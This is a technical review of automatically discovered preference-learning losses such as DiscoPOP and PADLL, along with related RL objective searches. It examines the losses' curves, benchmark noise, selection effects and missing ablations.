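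Some of the reasons also misdescribe the code. GPT-4 divided ρ by a temperature of 2 to curb overconfidence, and attributed the score of 7.869 to better-calibrated probabilities. But dividing ρ by 2 is the same as halving β, which allows the language model to move further from the reference model. For example, if nine raters in ten prefer a response, the ideal ρ rises from 44 at a β of 0.05 to 88 at a β of 0.025.

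Label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with something like 0.9 so that the model never aims for complete certainty, fared worst. GPT-4's first version would have done roughly this, with its minimum at a βρ of 2.25. It failed the automatic tests only because it returned one average for the batch instead of one value per pair. In the repaired version, GPT-4 multiplied a smoothing constant by zero and averaged two terms that should have had very different weights. The result is a logistic loss with a target of 0.45 and its minimum at a βρ of −0.20, or a ρ of −4 (all calculated for this reference from the code). This loss trains the model to slightly prefer the rejected response.

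That loss scored 6.425, the lowest in the log. GPT-4 concluded that label smoothing "may not align well with the objective of RLHF" and dropped it, although the run had not tested label smoothing. Like DiscoPOP, the faulty loss slopes upwards at the starting point, but it is convex, so it has no hump that a pair could cross and then continue to the right. If DiscoPOP's pairs had stayed in their dip, it might have scored similarly poorly.

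### The reason for PADLL, and the missing one for DiscoPOP

PADLL came two proposals later. GPT-4 first tried weighting recent examples more heavily, with a decay rate of 0.9. The code measures recency by a pair's position in the batch, which has nothing to do with its age. With two pairs per device, one pair got 10% less weight than the other. The loss scored 7.872, just below the plain logistic loss, and GPT-4 took this as a sign that recent examples matter.

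It then proposed making the decay depend on the pair. Pairs "heavily mismatched with the reference" would count for less, because they might be "outliers or errors". The resulting loss is PADLL, and the otherwise pointless factor of 0.9 in its formula seems to be left over from the decay rate.

PADLL's reason passes the first test easily, and statisticians give the same reason for their noise-robust losses. The code follows it only loosely, because it halves the weight of every pair with a negative ρ, however small the mismatch. The reason also implies that PADLL's lead over DPO should grow when more labels are wrong, but Lu and colleagues did not test this by flipping labels.

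So GPT-4 reached a sensible principle through reasoning with two faulty steps. Selection by score seems to have mattered more than understanding. In the image-classification experiment, Lu and colleagues compared searches that did and did not keep GPT-4's earlier thoughts in its context, and found the search robust to this choice. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its mistakes don't show how well a newer model would reason about its results.

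The public record for DiscoPOP is less complete. The printed log covers a different run, and the comments in DiscoPOP's code describe what the gate does but not why it is there. Lu and colleagues' README explains how to launch a new search and mentions no saved logs from earlier ones. It is unknown whether the original reason survives elsewhere. If it does, it would show whether GPT-4 gave a purpose for the exponential term, but it probably would not explain the hump, which depends on the unscaled gate.

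### A hand-made family with the same two losses

By the time of the search, a person had already joined the logistic and exponential losses in one formula. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, studied the α-loss, which for a margin z is

f(z) = α/(α − 1) · [1 − (1 + exp(−z))^(1/α − 1)].

At α = 1/2 this is the exponential loss. As α approaches 1 it becomes the logistic loss, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the sigmoid loss σ(−z). The formula comes from privacy research, where α describes an adversary trying to infer private information. At α = 1 the adversary refines a probability estimate, and at infinity commits to a single guess. Sypherd and colleagues extended the range of α below 1, which added the exponential loss.

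The slope of the loss is −σ(−z) · σ(z)^(1 − 1/α), which is DPO's slope multiplied by a power of σ(z). This extra factor shrinks the weight of badly ranked examples when α is above 1 and enlarges it when α is below 1. If z is the scaled margin βρ, the weight at +m divided by the weight at −m is exp(−m/α), and the best margin for a pair is α times the log-odds of the preference. The table gives both for a few values (calculated for this reference).

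| α | Loss | Best βρ if 90% prefer the response | Weight at 2 ÷ weight at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | exponential | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | logistic (DPO) | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| 2 | unnamed | 4.4 | 0.37 |
| infinite | sigmoid | as high as possible | 1 |

A single number, α, therefore controls the balance between well-ranked and badly ranked pairs, and this balance seemed to matter most among the discovered losses. Sypherd and colleagues recommend values above 1 to make a classifier more robust to flipped labels, and values below 1 to help it learn rare classes. In their experiments on images, the best α was usually between 0.8 and 8.

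Preference data contain many doubtful labels, so this advice would have favoured values above 1 and warned against adding an exponential term. One can check the advice by finding the α that would give each discovered loss its ratio at ±2 (again calculated for this reference).

| Loss | Matching α at ±2 | AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| PADLL | 1.53 | 14.07 |
| DiscoPOP | 1.07 | 13.21 |
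| DPO | 1 | 11.23 |
| DBAQL | 0.9 | 10.68 |
| CELL | 0.57 | 10.27 |

The five losses built only from logistic and exponential terms rank in exactly the order that the 2019 advice suggests, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison again relies on single training runs and a hand-picked margin, and the gap between DPO and DBAQL is smaller than the gap between the two DPO models. DBAQL's α is also within the recommended range, and the pure exponential loss matched the logistic one in Tang and colleagues' experiments once β was tuned. Still, a reader of the 2019 paper would have had a reason to try PADLL's weighting and to expect little from CELL.

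The same reader would not have arrived at DiscoPOP's dip and hump, because every α-loss decreases as the margin increases. *On the α-loss Landscape in the Logistic Model* (Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) notes that the α-loss is convex in the margin for α up to 1 and quasi-convex above it. DiscoPOP in effect uses α = 1 for negative margins and α = 1/2 for positive ones.

A person who wanted that change of weight without the hump could have joined the two curves at zero:

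f(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + 1 − ln 2 if βρ < 0,

f(βρ) = exp(−βρ) if βρ ≥ 0.

Both pieces equal 1 at zero, so the loss has no jump there. Its slope goes directly from −0.5 to −1 and never becomes positive. Away from the switching range, its slopes are practically the same as DiscoPOP's. The loss follows from a one-sentence principle: pairs that have moved the right way should get more weight than DPO gives them. Training a model with this loss would apply the third test to that principle.

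### An analysis that went further

Two years before DiscoPOP, a team with the same first author took a learned objective apart much more thoroughly. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, worked on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and makes the better actions more likely. (They abbreviate their algorithm as DPO, but it has no connection with direct preference optimization.)

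The advantage A measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour. The ratio r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, so it starts at 1 in every round of updates. PPO, the standard algorithm, raises r for better-than-average actions and lowers it for worse ones, and stops pushing once r has moved a fixed distance from 1.

The 2022 search looked for a better way to restrain the updates. It used a small neural network as the drift function, a penalty on changes to the agent's behaviour. *Mirror learning*, a theory of such algorithms, guarantees steady improvement and convergence to an optimal policy if the penalty meets certain conditions. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) lists them: the penalty must never be negative, and both the penalty and its gradient must be zero when the policy hasn't changed.

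The last condition means that the penalty can't change the direction of the first step. The nearest equivalent for a preference loss would be a rule that the curve must slope downwards at ρ = 0, which would have excluded DiscoPOP before training. People built the condition into the search space in 2022, but in 2024 they didn't require GPT-4's losses to follow the equivalent rule.

The network started near PPO's penalty and trained for two days on four GPUs, using a single simulated robot, the Ant. The result, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), also beat PPO on robots not used in training. Lu and colleagues plotted LPO's gradient against r and A and found three features.

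- When a bad action has already become much less likely, the gradient turns round and pushes its probability back up. They call this rollback.
- When a good action becomes more likely, the push fades gradually, and it fades fastest for the largest advantages, which may be estimation errors.
- Near r = 1 there are sharp spikes in the gradient.

They wrote the first two features into a closed formula. The agent maximises r·A minus the penalty

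max(0, (r − 1)A − 2·tanh((r − 1)A/2)) for A ≥ 0,

max(0, log(r)·A − 0.6·tanh(log(r)·A/0.6)) for A < 0.

One can check the features directly. Once an action has doubled its probability, an advantage of 1 gives a push of 0.79 and an advantage of 4 gives only 0.28. An action with an advantage of −1 loses probability until r reaches about 0.56, and below that the push reverses. (These values are calculated for this reference.)

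The formula matched the learned network and outperformed PPO across most of the tasks, with ten random seeds per task and no new tuning. The comparison included a set of small video games unlike the robot tasks. If the agent doesn't give up on actions that look bad or rush towards those that look good, as the reading suggests, its choices should also stay more varied. On the Ant, the entropy of its policy did stay well above PPO's throughout training.

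The spikes are the closest parallel to DiscoPOP's hump, because both are unexpected features next to the starting point. They appeared consistently in the networks that started from PPO, so an analyst could easily have taken them for an insight. The researchers added them to the formula, saw no improvement, and concluded that they were probably artifacts of the network. The spikes did not appear in a version learned from scratch. Nobody tested DiscoPOP's hump this way.

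This work nearly meets the whole standard. Its main weakness is that the formula contains both useful features, so the results don't show how much each contributes. Lu and colleagues also warn that the search may have adapted to details of one PPO implementation.

Rollback was already part of a hand-designed method from 2020, which the 2022 paper cites. Keeping an agent's choices varied was also an established aim, usually pursued with an explicit entropy bonus. The fading push, the stronger caution for larger advantages, and the combination of these with rollback appear to have come from the search. People then put the network into a form that others could read, as Alfano and colleagues later did with TA-MPO.

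### Agents that extract their own principles

Newer searches also automate the explanation. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system in which agents running on Gemini 3 Pro propose an algorithm, implement it, check the code against the proposal, train a model and write a diagnosis. An archive keeps all of this, including each algorithm's ancestry, for use in later proposals, whereas GPT-4 received only a single score.

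POISE started from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. POISE evaluated GRPO and 63 variants by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The best variant raised a weighted average over six test sets from 47.8 to 52.5.

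Most of this gain comes from solving five more problems on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, which accounts for 3.3 of the 4.6 points (calculated from the published weights). The same weighted average guided the search, so the best of 63 variants probably benefited from some luck.

The diagnosis behind the winning line of variants has two parts. The first is "analytic-variance scaling", which divides by √(mean of squares − square of mean) to strengthen the signal from rare successes. As printed, this expression is the standard deviation, which GRPO already divides by, and the two formulas differ only in how they prevent division by zero. If one answer in eight is correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 under both formulas (calculated for this reference).

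The change did make a difference relative to the variant's immediate parent, which scaled rewards over the whole batch, but it can't explain an improvement over GRPO itself. The variant also introduced a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a lower entropy coefficient, and Xia and colleagues say in their appendix that the gain reflects several coordinated changes. A convincing principle can therefore have a derivation and a higher score even when the step it describes changes almost nothing.

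The second part, validity masking, is a better candidate, because a person could have derived it on paper from the formula for the advantage. Suppose badly formatted answers get a reward of −1 and well-formatted wrong ones get 0. In a group with four of each, the mean is −0.5, so every well-formatted wrong answer gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. Computing the statistics only over the well-formatted answers removes this advantage. Adding the mask raised the average from 50.9 to 52.5, although performance on the 2024 AIME fell.

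The clearest general principle was to put pressure on length only where the model already answered correctly. The best variants did this in a separate branch, where the researchers asked for shorter answers without a loss of accuracy. One of them cut the average answer from 474 to 336 words and raised average accuracy from 47.8 to 51.7. Variants with poorly calibrated pressure made worse trade-offs. The principle covers several algorithms with different formulas, so it partly meets the second test.

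Xia and colleagues describe their interpretations as "evidence-grounded hypotheses" and say they have not identified which component causes each gain. Automating the diagnosis produces more explanations, but each still needs an ablation.

### Does search go beyond human design?

Sakana AI presented the 2024 search as a way past the limits of human creativity. The best evidence for this view comes from reinforcement learning. The 2022 network started near PPO and could have kept PPO's penalty by learning to add nothing. Instead, it learned a different penalty that worked better on new tasks, so experts had missed an improvement despite years of studying PPO.

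Searches also follow paths that people would probably abandon. POISE's best algorithm descends from a variant that scored 44.2, well below plain GRPO's 47.8. In 11 of 21 comparable rounds, the strongest descendant came from a parent other than the highest-scoring one selected. DiscoPOP belongs to a class of curves that theorists had excluded by assumption, yet it trains a good model, so its discovery showed that the usual conditions on a preference loss are not necessary for success.

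A person could arguably have derived the same principles, since DiscoPOP's two components and its tails are standard. The shift of weight towards well-ranked pairs follows from a 2019 formula or from ordinary worries about bad labels. Nobody would have designed the hump, but there is no evidence that it helps. Alfano and colleagues' search likewise kept returning to existing losses, DPO and CPO, unless it could also vary the outer function.

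The comparison in the 2024 search was also uneven. The reported losses are the best of about 100 attempts, whereas the hand-made losses were tested at a single value of β, with no search over their variants. A difference in results may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than any difference in imagination.

For preference losses, the evidence seems to favor the view that automated discovery has not revealed principles beyond those a person could have derived. A person could have derived the principles that have some support, and nothing so far supports the feature that a person would not have derived. For reinforcement learning, the 2022 result supports the opposite view much better, because the features read off the plots were then tested.

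A fairer comparison would tune the α-loss, which has one adjustable constant. Training with ten values of that constant, using three random seeds for each, would take about 15 hours on the machine that Lu and colleagues used, less than a third of the time their search took. If the best of those runs matched DiscoPOP and PADLL on the held-out tasks, there would be little reason to think that the search had found anything that a person with a textbook and the same hardware could not have found.

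## What the curve leaves unexplained

Anyone can calculate the slope of DiscoPOP's one-line formula at any margin, but this doesn't settle whether DiscoPOP is a better loss than DPO's. The slope is also only part of what determines how the model changes, and some losses from the same search don't have a fixed curve.

### How noisy one MT-Bench score is

On the search benchmark, the seven selected losses scored between 7.90 and 7.98, and DPO scored 7.89. Each figure comes from a single trained model. Lu and colleagues generated the answers by random sampling, so the same model would score somewhat differently on a second attempt, and retraining with another random seed would change the score again.

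A single grade can change a score in the published run log by more than DiscoPOP's lead over DPO. One proposal, a squared logistic loss, scored 7.600629, which is 1,208.5 divided by 159. The other scores in the log are averages over 160 grades, so one grade must be missing. If it was a 1, including it would lower the score by 0.04.

*CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on bias in AI judges, gives error margins for the same 80 questions. One GPT model's average score had a 95% interval of ±0.11 to ±0.16, depending on which of five judges graded it. The interval for the difference between two models is about ±0.16 to ±0.23 if their errors are independent. Two losses from the search are compared on the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but retraining adds noise that these intervals probably don't cover.

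The 2024 results also allow a rough estimate of how much a single score varies between repeats. The two DPO models' scores differ by 0.08, and DPO's score differs by 0.18 from that of the near-copy that GPT-4 proposed first in the log. Treating both comparisons as repeats of the same experiment gives a standard deviation of about 0.10 for a single score (calculated for this reference). The estimate rests on only two differences, but it is in line with the published intervals.

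Grading the same answers again would not help much. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge ten models ten times on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. The sets of top models never changed, but four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate, mainly because the number of questions was limited. The ten models came from four companies, so they were probably much less alike than two Gemma models that differ only in their loss function.

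A stricter test is whether a difference would hold with a different judge. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine judges grade 42 systems from 0 to 5. With 30 MT-Bench questions and one judge, the smallest detectable difference was 0.63 points. Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers, and all were below the benchmark's detection limit. The limit doesn't transfer directly to the 2024 search, because MT-Bench's own instructions and ten-point scale separate systems better than Anand's general ones. But even a fifth of that limit would exceed DiscoPOP's lead of 0.03 and the 0.09 lead of DBAQL, the top scorer.

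### Picking the best of a hundred

When a search keeps only its best scores, noise looks like a gain. Suppose 100 losses all have a true score of 7.75, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 0.10. The best measured score will be 8.00 on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. The table compares the expected top seven scores in this imaginary search, calculated for this reference, with the real ones.

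| Rank | Expected score if all 100 losses are equal | Score of the discovered loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 7.978 (DBAQL) |
| 2 | 7.96 | 7.953 (AQL) |
| 3 | 7.94 | 7.941 (PADLL) |
| 4 | 7.93 | 7.931 (AQFL) |
| 5 | 7.92 | 7.925 (CELL) |
| 6 | 7.91 | 7.916 (DiscoPOP) |
| 7 | 7.90 | 7.900 (PFL) |

The imaginary search reproduces the published list to within about 0.02, even though its losses are all equally good and all worse than DPO. The match doesn't prove that the real losses are equal, because the value of 7.75 was chosen to make the numbers fit. The real losses did differ, since the faulty label-smoothing loss scored only 6.425. But the MT-Bench scores alone are not good evidence that any of the seven beats DPO.

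Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied the same problem in searches where a language model writes programs. They ran three search strategies on five tasks, with 40 random seeds each. On one task, the strategy that did worst with a single seed did best when they kept the top result of all 40. Another task used a random workload for every evaluation, so they evaluated each seed's best program again so that its score wouldn't depend on one lucky workload.

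Lu and colleagues do not report retraining the seven selected preference losses with new seeds, although they averaged over three runs when they tested the robustness of the image-classification search. Retraining all seven once would have taken about three and a half hours on their machine.

The held-out tasks provide a partial check because they use different questions. But if the AlpacaEval tests used the same trained models as the search, which seems likely, a lucky training run would have raised both the search and AlpacaEval scores. The held-out results also helped Lu and colleagues decide which loss to call DiscoPOP, so they are not a fully independent test of that loss.

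DiscoPOP was also chosen as the headline result for its unusual shape. DBAQL had the best search score, and the held-out win rates favoured PADLL, which beats DiscoPOP on six of the eight measures for dialogue and summarization. Neither loss has DiscoPOP's dip and hump, so the post hoc analysis would have looked quite different if either had been chosen.

### Losses without a fixed curve

DBAQL, AQL and AQFL use whole-batch statistics, so a pair's weight can depend on the other pairs in the batch. This hardly matters for AQL, because the batch shifts its gate by at most 0.005 nats in either direction. The effect is much larger for DBAQL and AQFL.

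The statistics are also computed over a very small batch. Each update used 128 pairs, but each GPU computed the loss on only two at a time, so the statistics for a pair come from that pair and one other chosen at random.

In AQFL's blend of the logistic and hinge losses, the logistic share is σ(0.1 · |ρ − q|), which is 50% when ρ equals the threshold q and approaches 100% far from it. In GPT-4's code, the threshold is

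q = 0.95 · s · m + 0.05 · σ(mean of ρ),

where s is the standard deviation of ρ in the batch and m is the average of σ(−ρ), which is roughly the share of pairs with a negative ρ. (The paper's formula for the threshold has a bracket in the wrong place.)

DPO gives a pair with a ρ of 30 and β at 0.05 a weight of 0.18, regardless of its neighbour. The table shows the pair's weight under AQFL, calculated for this report from the code.

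| Neighbour's ρ | Threshold q | Logistic share | Weight of the pair at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.16 |
| −20 | 16.8 | 79% | 0.11 |
| −50 | 26.9 | 58% | 0.04 |
| −60 | 30.2 | 51% | 0.16 |

The drop to 0.04 and the sudden recovery come from shifts in the blend of hinge and logistic loss. When the neighbour is at −50, the threshold lies just below the pair, so raising the pair's ρ shifts the blend away from the hinge loss, which is zero there, and towards the logistic loss, which is 0.20. This increase cancels much of the downward slope. When the neighbour is at −60, the threshold lies just above the pair, so raising ρ shifts the blend towards the hinge loss and makes the slope steeper.

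Neighbours as low as −50 are uncommon. If the margins in the DPO run described earlier followed a bell curve, about 4% of pairs would fall below that value. But almost a quarter of that run's held-out pairs had a negative ρ, and most neighbours with a negative ρ shift the threshold noticeably.

DBAQL depends on the neighbour in a stranger way, and the effect appears early in training. The blend depends on the variance of ρ, which automatic differentiation includes in the gradient. A larger variance shifts the blend from the exponential loss, which is about 1 near zero, to the logistic loss, which is about 0.69. Training can therefore lower the loss by pushing the two pairs' values of ρ apart.

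Suppose the two pairs have ρ values of 0.25 and −0.25. The slope is −2.24 for the first and +0.80 for the second, so training pushes the second pair in the wrong direction. Near zero, this happens whenever the two are between about 0.24 and 2.8 nats apart (again calculated from the code). The cause is the same as for DiscoPOP's hump. On average, training still pushes the two pairs in the right direction, because the extra terms nearly cancel. Even so, this could be one reason DBAQL did worse on the held-out tasks than its mild curve would suggest.

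A different number of pairs per GPU would change both losses. With one pair, the variance is undefined, and PyTorch returns NaN by default. Lu and colleagues used two pairs per GPU in all their preference experiments, so their results don't show how much the number matters.

*AutoPref*, the 2026 search for routing and scheduling losses, separates these two influences. Gu and colleagues split each objective into a loss for the pair and a weight that may depend on all the solutions sampled for the same problem. They first searched for the pair loss with all weights equal, then fixed it and searched for the weights. This makes it possible to read the pair loss by itself and measure what the weighting adds. But the best pair loss under equal weights may not be the best once the weights vary, so the search may miss the best combination, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

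### From the slope to the model

A pair's update is the product of the loss's slope and the gradient of ρ. Even when the loss has a fixed curve, a plot shows only the slope, and the gradient of ρ can vary widely between pairs. For a one-token response with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to the token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The gradients for the chosen tokens' scores can therefore differ by a factor of 99 between two pairs at the same point on the curve.

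*Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains one divided by that probability. As the rejected response becomes rarer, a given absolute change in its probability therefore affects the loss more, even if the slope with respect to βρ stays the same.

The curve also doesn't show where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at the worst point, averaged over ten runs. Variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most. IPO's squared loss produced similar behaviour, so the effect isn't specific to the logistic curve.

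Their theory attributes the effect to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The more similar the representations are, the more probability the chosen response tends to lose. In a larger experiment, they used DPO to train a Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing pairs with very similar representations prevented this drop more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss. A plot against ρ could not have revealed the problem, because ρ can rise as intended while the chosen response becomes less likely.

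Updates on other pairs also move a pair's margin, which is why the curve alone can't account for DiscoPOP's escape from its dip.

The order of the updates matters too. AdamW's running average of gradient sizes reaches back about 1,000 updates at the usual setting, and the preference runs lasted only about 105 updates, so the earliest gradients still affect the step size at the end. DiscoPOP's first gradient is 1.57 times as large as DPO's. If that ratio lasted for ten updates and the gradients were identical afterwards, DiscoPOP's final steps would be about 6% smaller than DPO's (calculated for this reference). This effect is small, but it depends on the order in which the pairs passed through different parts of the curve, which the curve doesn't show.

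### Accuracy and benchmark scores

DiscoPOP had the lowest held-out accuracy of the four losses that Lu and colleagues compared, yet it scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO and the hinge loss. Four models are too few to show that the two measures are only weakly related. Their MT-Bench scores range only from 7.881 to 7.941, less than the estimated noise in a single score, so noise could easily hide even a close relationship with accuracy.

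There are still reasons to expect accuracy and MT-Bench scores to differ. Accuracy depends only on the sign of ρ, so a pair with ρ = −0.1 counts the same as one with ρ = −100. Accuracy is also measured on responses from an existing dataset, some of which the trained model would rarely write, whereas MT-Bench scores are based on the model's own answers.

Held-out losses can't be compared across objectives, because each objective defines the loss differently. Comparing objectives therefore requires generating answers and judging them, which is noisy. Alfano and colleagues cite this noise as one reason for testing preference objectives on simulated robots.

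### Replications and ablations that are missing

No outside group seems to have published a DiscoPOP test with settings and scores in 2025 or 2026. This is a little surprising, since Hugging Face's trainer includes the loss and a run takes half an hour on eight GPUs. Alfano and colleagues' 2025 comparison on the same preference data did not include DiscoPOP.

A replication would have to retrain DPO as well, because old benchmark scores don't hold under new judges. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated released Llama 3 models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of an older GPT-4 model. All the preference-tuned models scored below the supervised baseline, and their ranking differed substantially from the one in earlier reports.

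Each loss would also need its own settings for a fair comparison. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025) found that DPO, a length-normalised DPO and SimPO perform similarly at their best settings but respond very differently to less suitable ones. DiscoPOP may lead DPO on AlpacaEval only because the search's fixed β and learning rate suit it better.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the benchmark. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it would take about 200 runs per loss to have an 80% chance of detecting a true MT-Bench lead as small as DiscoPOP's. AlpacaEval is more practical. If results varied between runs by 1.5 percentage points, which is a guess, about nine runs per loss would be enough to detect a true lead of 2 points. (Both figures were calculated for this reference.)

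The most useful ablation would separate the hump from the extra weight that DiscoPOP gives to well-ranked pairs. The previous section described a loss with the extra weight and no hump, which joins the logistic and exponential curves at zero. The reverse is also possible:

f(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + (1 − ln 2) · σ(βρ/τ), with τ = 0.05.

This is DPO's loss plus a smooth step. The step is flat far from zero, so both tails have DPO's slope. With β = 0.05, the loss rises between ρ values of about −2.3 and 2.4, and its slope at the start of training is +1.03 (calculated for this reference). Together with DPO and DiscoPOP, this gives all four combinations.

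| | DPO's weight on the right | Extra weight on the right |
|---|---|---|
| No hump | DPO | logistic and exponential curves joined at zero |
| Hump | DPO plus a smooth step | DiscoPOP |

Besides the label-flipping test proposed earlier, several other experiments also seem to be missing from the literature:

- retraining all seven selected losses with new seeds and scoring them again on MT-Bench
- training DBAQL and AQFL with the batch statistics treated as constants during differentiation, and with different numbers of pairs per GPU
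- tuning β and the learning rate separately for DPO and DiscoPOP

- logging the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately from the first update of a DiscoPOP run
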